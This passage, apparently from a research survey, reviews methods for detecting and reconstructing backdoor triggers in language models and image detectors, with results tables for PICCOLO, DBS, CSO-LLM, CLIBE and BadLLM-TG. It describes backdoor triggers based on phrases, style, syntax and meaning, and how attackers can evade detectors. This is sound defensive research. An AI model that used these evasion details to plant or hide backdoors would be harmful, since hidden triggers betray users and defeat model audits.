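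The perfect scores in that round are also less impressive than they look, because the test set contained only 12 models, whose triggers and responses were fixed phrases. Fine-tuning had made these phrases easy to extract. For example, a backdoored model given the word "mercury" would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". The testers then trained models to respond to a trigger less predictably, for example by answering the question and then advertising an invented product. BAIT would have no fixed response to reconstruct in these models, and the list of results includes no later language-model round.

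Object detection was a better test of trigger synthesis. An object detector predicts many boxes per image, so a scanner has to consider which object the trigger affects, which label it produces and which box it changes. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took about 50 hours per model, but the August 2022 round allowed only ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN first searches for a patch that changes all the boxes, then concentrates on those that respond most, and it finished in a few hundred seconds. To narrow the search, ODSCAN considers only polygon-shaped patches, so it does not search for triggers that cover the whole image.

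Natural backdoors in clean models caused persistent false alarms. Purdue's Ex-Ray checks whether a synthesised trigger changes the same internal features that distinguish real images of the two classes, such as dogs and trucks. If so, Ex-Ray dismisses the trigger as natural. The team reports that this raised the accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

Some detectors also relied on the labelled training models. SRI's TopoTrigger synthesises several possible triggers and gives their shape, colour and effect to a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. Someone who has downloaded one suspicious model would rarely have hundreds of similar models already labelled as clean or backdoored.

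Reese and colleagues add that trigger synthesis needs a lot of computation and careful tuning. It also works less well when several triggers lead to the same label, or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. Moving a method from images to text took substantial work, even when the basic idea stayed the same.

None of the TrojAI triggers described is computed separately for each input. Some image triggers worked only in a certain colour, in a certain position or on a certain class, but the pattern was fixed. The closest to sample-specific were photo filters and, in one grid world, a fixed formula that rescaled everything the agent observed. The text triggers were words and phrases, and none changed a whole text. TrojAI's results therefore don't show whether synthesis can find triggers that can't be reused across inputs.

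### Why text is harder to search

Gradient descent can improve a candidate image trigger by changing pixel brightness in small steps, but it can't move gradually from the word "dog" to the word "truck" because there is nothing halfway between them.

There are also too many phrases to try them all. A modern language model may have a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, which gives more than three quadrillion possible three-token triggers.

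Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label in turn. A similar search is possible for a language model that sorts reviews into "positive" and "negative", but a model that writes free text has too many possible responses to test one by one.

Words that naturally suggest a label cause false alarms. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review makes even a clean model more likely to label it "positive". Wings cause similar false alarms in a trigger search for the label "airplane".

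Two methods from the Purdue team, PICCOLO and DBS, get around the first problem by mixing words. They replace each unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word or token in the vocabulary, and adjust these by gradient descent. The result must eventually settle on real words. DBS controls this with a number T, called the temperature, and gives token i the probability

exp(wᵢ/T) / Σ exp(wⱼ/T)

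where w is the list of scores that the search adjusts. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first token gets a probability of 67% at T = 1 and 99% at T = 0.2. A low temperature produces a clear choice but makes the search likely to get stuck, so DBS starts with a higher temperature and lowers it as the search proceeds.

PICCOLO finds likely trigger words rather than trying to recover the exact trigger, then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. The PICCOLO paper reports an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

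### Recovering the attacker's phrase

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, note that earlier methods had not been shown to recover the attacker's actual trigger. (This Li is not the one who led the work on ISSBA.) Their own method searches real tokens directly. To test the label "positive", it gives each candidate phrase z the score

M(z) + λ·K(z)

and looks for the lowest. M(z) is the average probability of the correct label minus that of "positive" when z is added to negative reviews, so it is low when z flips the label. K(z) measures how similar the model's internal features for z are to those for genuine positive reviews, which penalises words like "magnificent". The method also excludes the most obviously positive words at the start. It keeps the 20 best single tokens, tries adding every remaining token to each, keeps the 20 best pairs, and repeats this for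 triples.

The researchers tested it on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small language model, trained to classify film reviews. Five had a backdoor triggered by "Tell me seriously". In all five, "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens. The full phrase ranked first in one model and second in another, the only two for which the paper lists triples. The method's detection scores separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results.

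The same team developed the method further. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, replace K(z) with a penalty on the direction in which a phrase moves the model's internal features. Let φ(x) be the features of a negative review x, and x' a genuine positive review. The new penalty is the average of

cos(φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x') − φ(x))

where x + z is the review with the phrase added, and cos is 1 for changes in the same direction and −1 for changes in opposite directions. An ordinary positive word moves the review towards the genuine positive ones. A backdoor trigger can change the label without moving the review that way.

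In one backdoored FLAN-T5-small model, "seriously" ranked 830th among single tokens when the researchers used M(z) alone, and second when they added the new penalty. "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

One version of CSO-LLM searches real tokens and can recover the trigger, while the other searches continuous token embeddings and can only detect a backdoor. The defender chooses the layer and the weight λ by planting a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and picking the settings that best find it.

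The researchers tested four models from the FLAN-T5 and Qwen3 families with two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and "mb". The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, trained to sort questions into seven topics. A detection counts only if the method names the right target label:

| Method | Backdoored models detected (of 40) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered (of 60) |
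|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 38 | 1 | 55 |
| CSO-LLM, continuous | 35 | 2 | – |
| Same search without the penalty | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| DBS | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The comparison without the penalty is the most informative because the search is otherwise the same. DBS and PICCOLO may be at a disadvantage because they were designed for older and smaller models.

Searching real tokens is slow. On a smaller Qwen3 model with two labels, it took about 23 hours, compared with 20 minutes for the continuous version. The search covered only about 58,000 English tokens, on the assumption that an attacker would avoid conspicuous foreign ones.

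An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that itself suggests the target label. CSO-LLM still detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but none with "fabulous magnificent". The latter trigger was less precise, however, because other positive words used in its place activated the backdoor in a median of 42% of cases, compared with 13% in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously".

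Li and colleagues treat the language model as a classifier with one-token answers and leave free text to future work. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies CSO to models on two summarisation datasets, where the backdoor makes responses longer. A defender can measure length without knowing what words the attacker wants. Across Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with up to 12 billion parameters, CSO recovered 24 to 30 of 30 tokens of the trigger "Tell me seriously", while another search recovered 7 to 19. For the trigger "Briefly", CSO scored 14 to 19 out of 20 and the other search scored zero.

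All of these triggers are fixed words or phrases, the text equivalent of a white square.

### When the trigger is a style, a structure or a meaning

A text trigger can also be a property of the whole text. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, study three kinds:

- **Style.** The attacker rewrites a text as poetry or song lyrics, for example.
- **Syntax.** The attacker rewrites it with a particular sentence structure. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure."
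- **Perplexity.** The attacker has a language model continue the text. Machine-written text is usually more predictable than human writing, and the classifier learns to recognise the difference.

The words that carry the trigger differ between texts. Style and syntax triggers resemble photo filters because the attacker applies the same rule to every input. The perplexity trigger is closer to the input-aware image attack because a network generates new text for each input. However, nothing in its design prevents one text's continuation from triggering the backdoor when added to another text.

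The trigger can also be a topic or meaning. *Lethe* (2025) calls backdoors that respond to meaning or syntax "triggerless" because they have no fixed trigger words. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that a trigger can consist of short strings scattered through a conversation.

Zeng and colleagues tested PICCOLO and DBS on these backdoors in BERT and RoBERTa, two common language models, trained for four classification tasks. They also tested CLIBE, their own detector. Each combination of trigger, task and model had 40 backdoored and 40 clean models. These are the average AUCs:

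| Trigger | PICCOLO | DBS | CLIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Style | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Syntax | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.97 |

For style and syntax triggers, PICCOLO and DBS did little better than guessing on average, but results varied widely. DBS separated style-backdoored RoBERTa models from clean ones perfectly on one set of film reviews, but its AUC was 0.37 on another set of reviews. Both methods look for words that trigger the backdoor in many texts, and a style may produce such words by accident in some cases but not in others.

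PICCOLO reported good results on two attacks of this kind. Zeng and colleagues found that success on the syntax attack depended heavily on which clean texts the search used. They estimate that if the texts were chosen at random, the search would have less than a 5% chance of finding words that work on 80% of them.

CLIBE tests for a backdoor by slightly changing the model's weights rather than searching for a trigger. It chooses a change that gives a few texts a particular label, then checks whether other texts receive that label too. In a backdoored model, the change tends to activate the backdoor and so affects many texts. The method resembles BAN's use of neuron noise on image classifiers. CLIBE did badly in the *CSO-LLM* tests, where it flagged every clean model, but those tests used fixed triggers and different types of model, so its settings may not have suited them.

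A synthesis method can allow the trigger to vary by searching for a rule instead of a phrase. In *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a large language model follows a written instruction to add a trigger to each text. It revises the instruction based on the suspect model's responses, which show how well the instruction works. The same instruction can add different words to different texts. The defender then retrains the suspect model on the altered texts with their correct labels.

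The researchers tested this on BERT models with four kinds of trigger and compared it with ONION, a filter that removes words that make a text less natural. Averaged over three datasets, the attack success rates were:

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | BadLLM-TG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.7% | 87.5% | 4.9% |
| Biblical style | 85.1% | 81.5% | 18.7% |
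| Sentence structure | 95.5% | 93.8% | 19.0% |

ONION is roughly the text equivalent of a defence that locates and removes an image trigger. It fails when the trigger is a style or sentence structure, which has no single odd word to remove, and even when it is a fixed sentence made of ordinary words.

BadLLM-TG reports the most encouraging results for synthesis on text triggers that vary with the input. However, its defender holds the poisoned training data, a fifth of which carries the trigger, so the language model can learn from real examples before it starts searching. A customer with only the finished model has no such examples. Accuracy also fell from 90.6% to 70.3% in one of the sentence-structure tests. As with repairs to image classifiers, a defence can succeed without finding the trigger. MuScleLoRA, a training method that never looks for one, reduced the attack success rate of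 the biblical style to 19.5%.

The only available test on a trigger based on meaning is small, and its result is discouraging. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has a language model generate text freely, which may repeat poisoned training examples, and then looks for recurring phrases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, but it is designed mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's sampling step on a backdoor that responds to people who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

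There seems to be no published test of attribution methods, the text counterpart of saliency maps, on triggers of these kinds. SRI found that a trigger word in a backdoored BERT model draws the network's attention away from the rest of the text, but a style has no single word that could do this. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models with one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when the prompt contains a fixed sequence. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but these were not always the ones that controlled the switch. If a style or a topic also produced one consistent feature, a defender could search for that feature instead of the words, as FeatureRE does for images.
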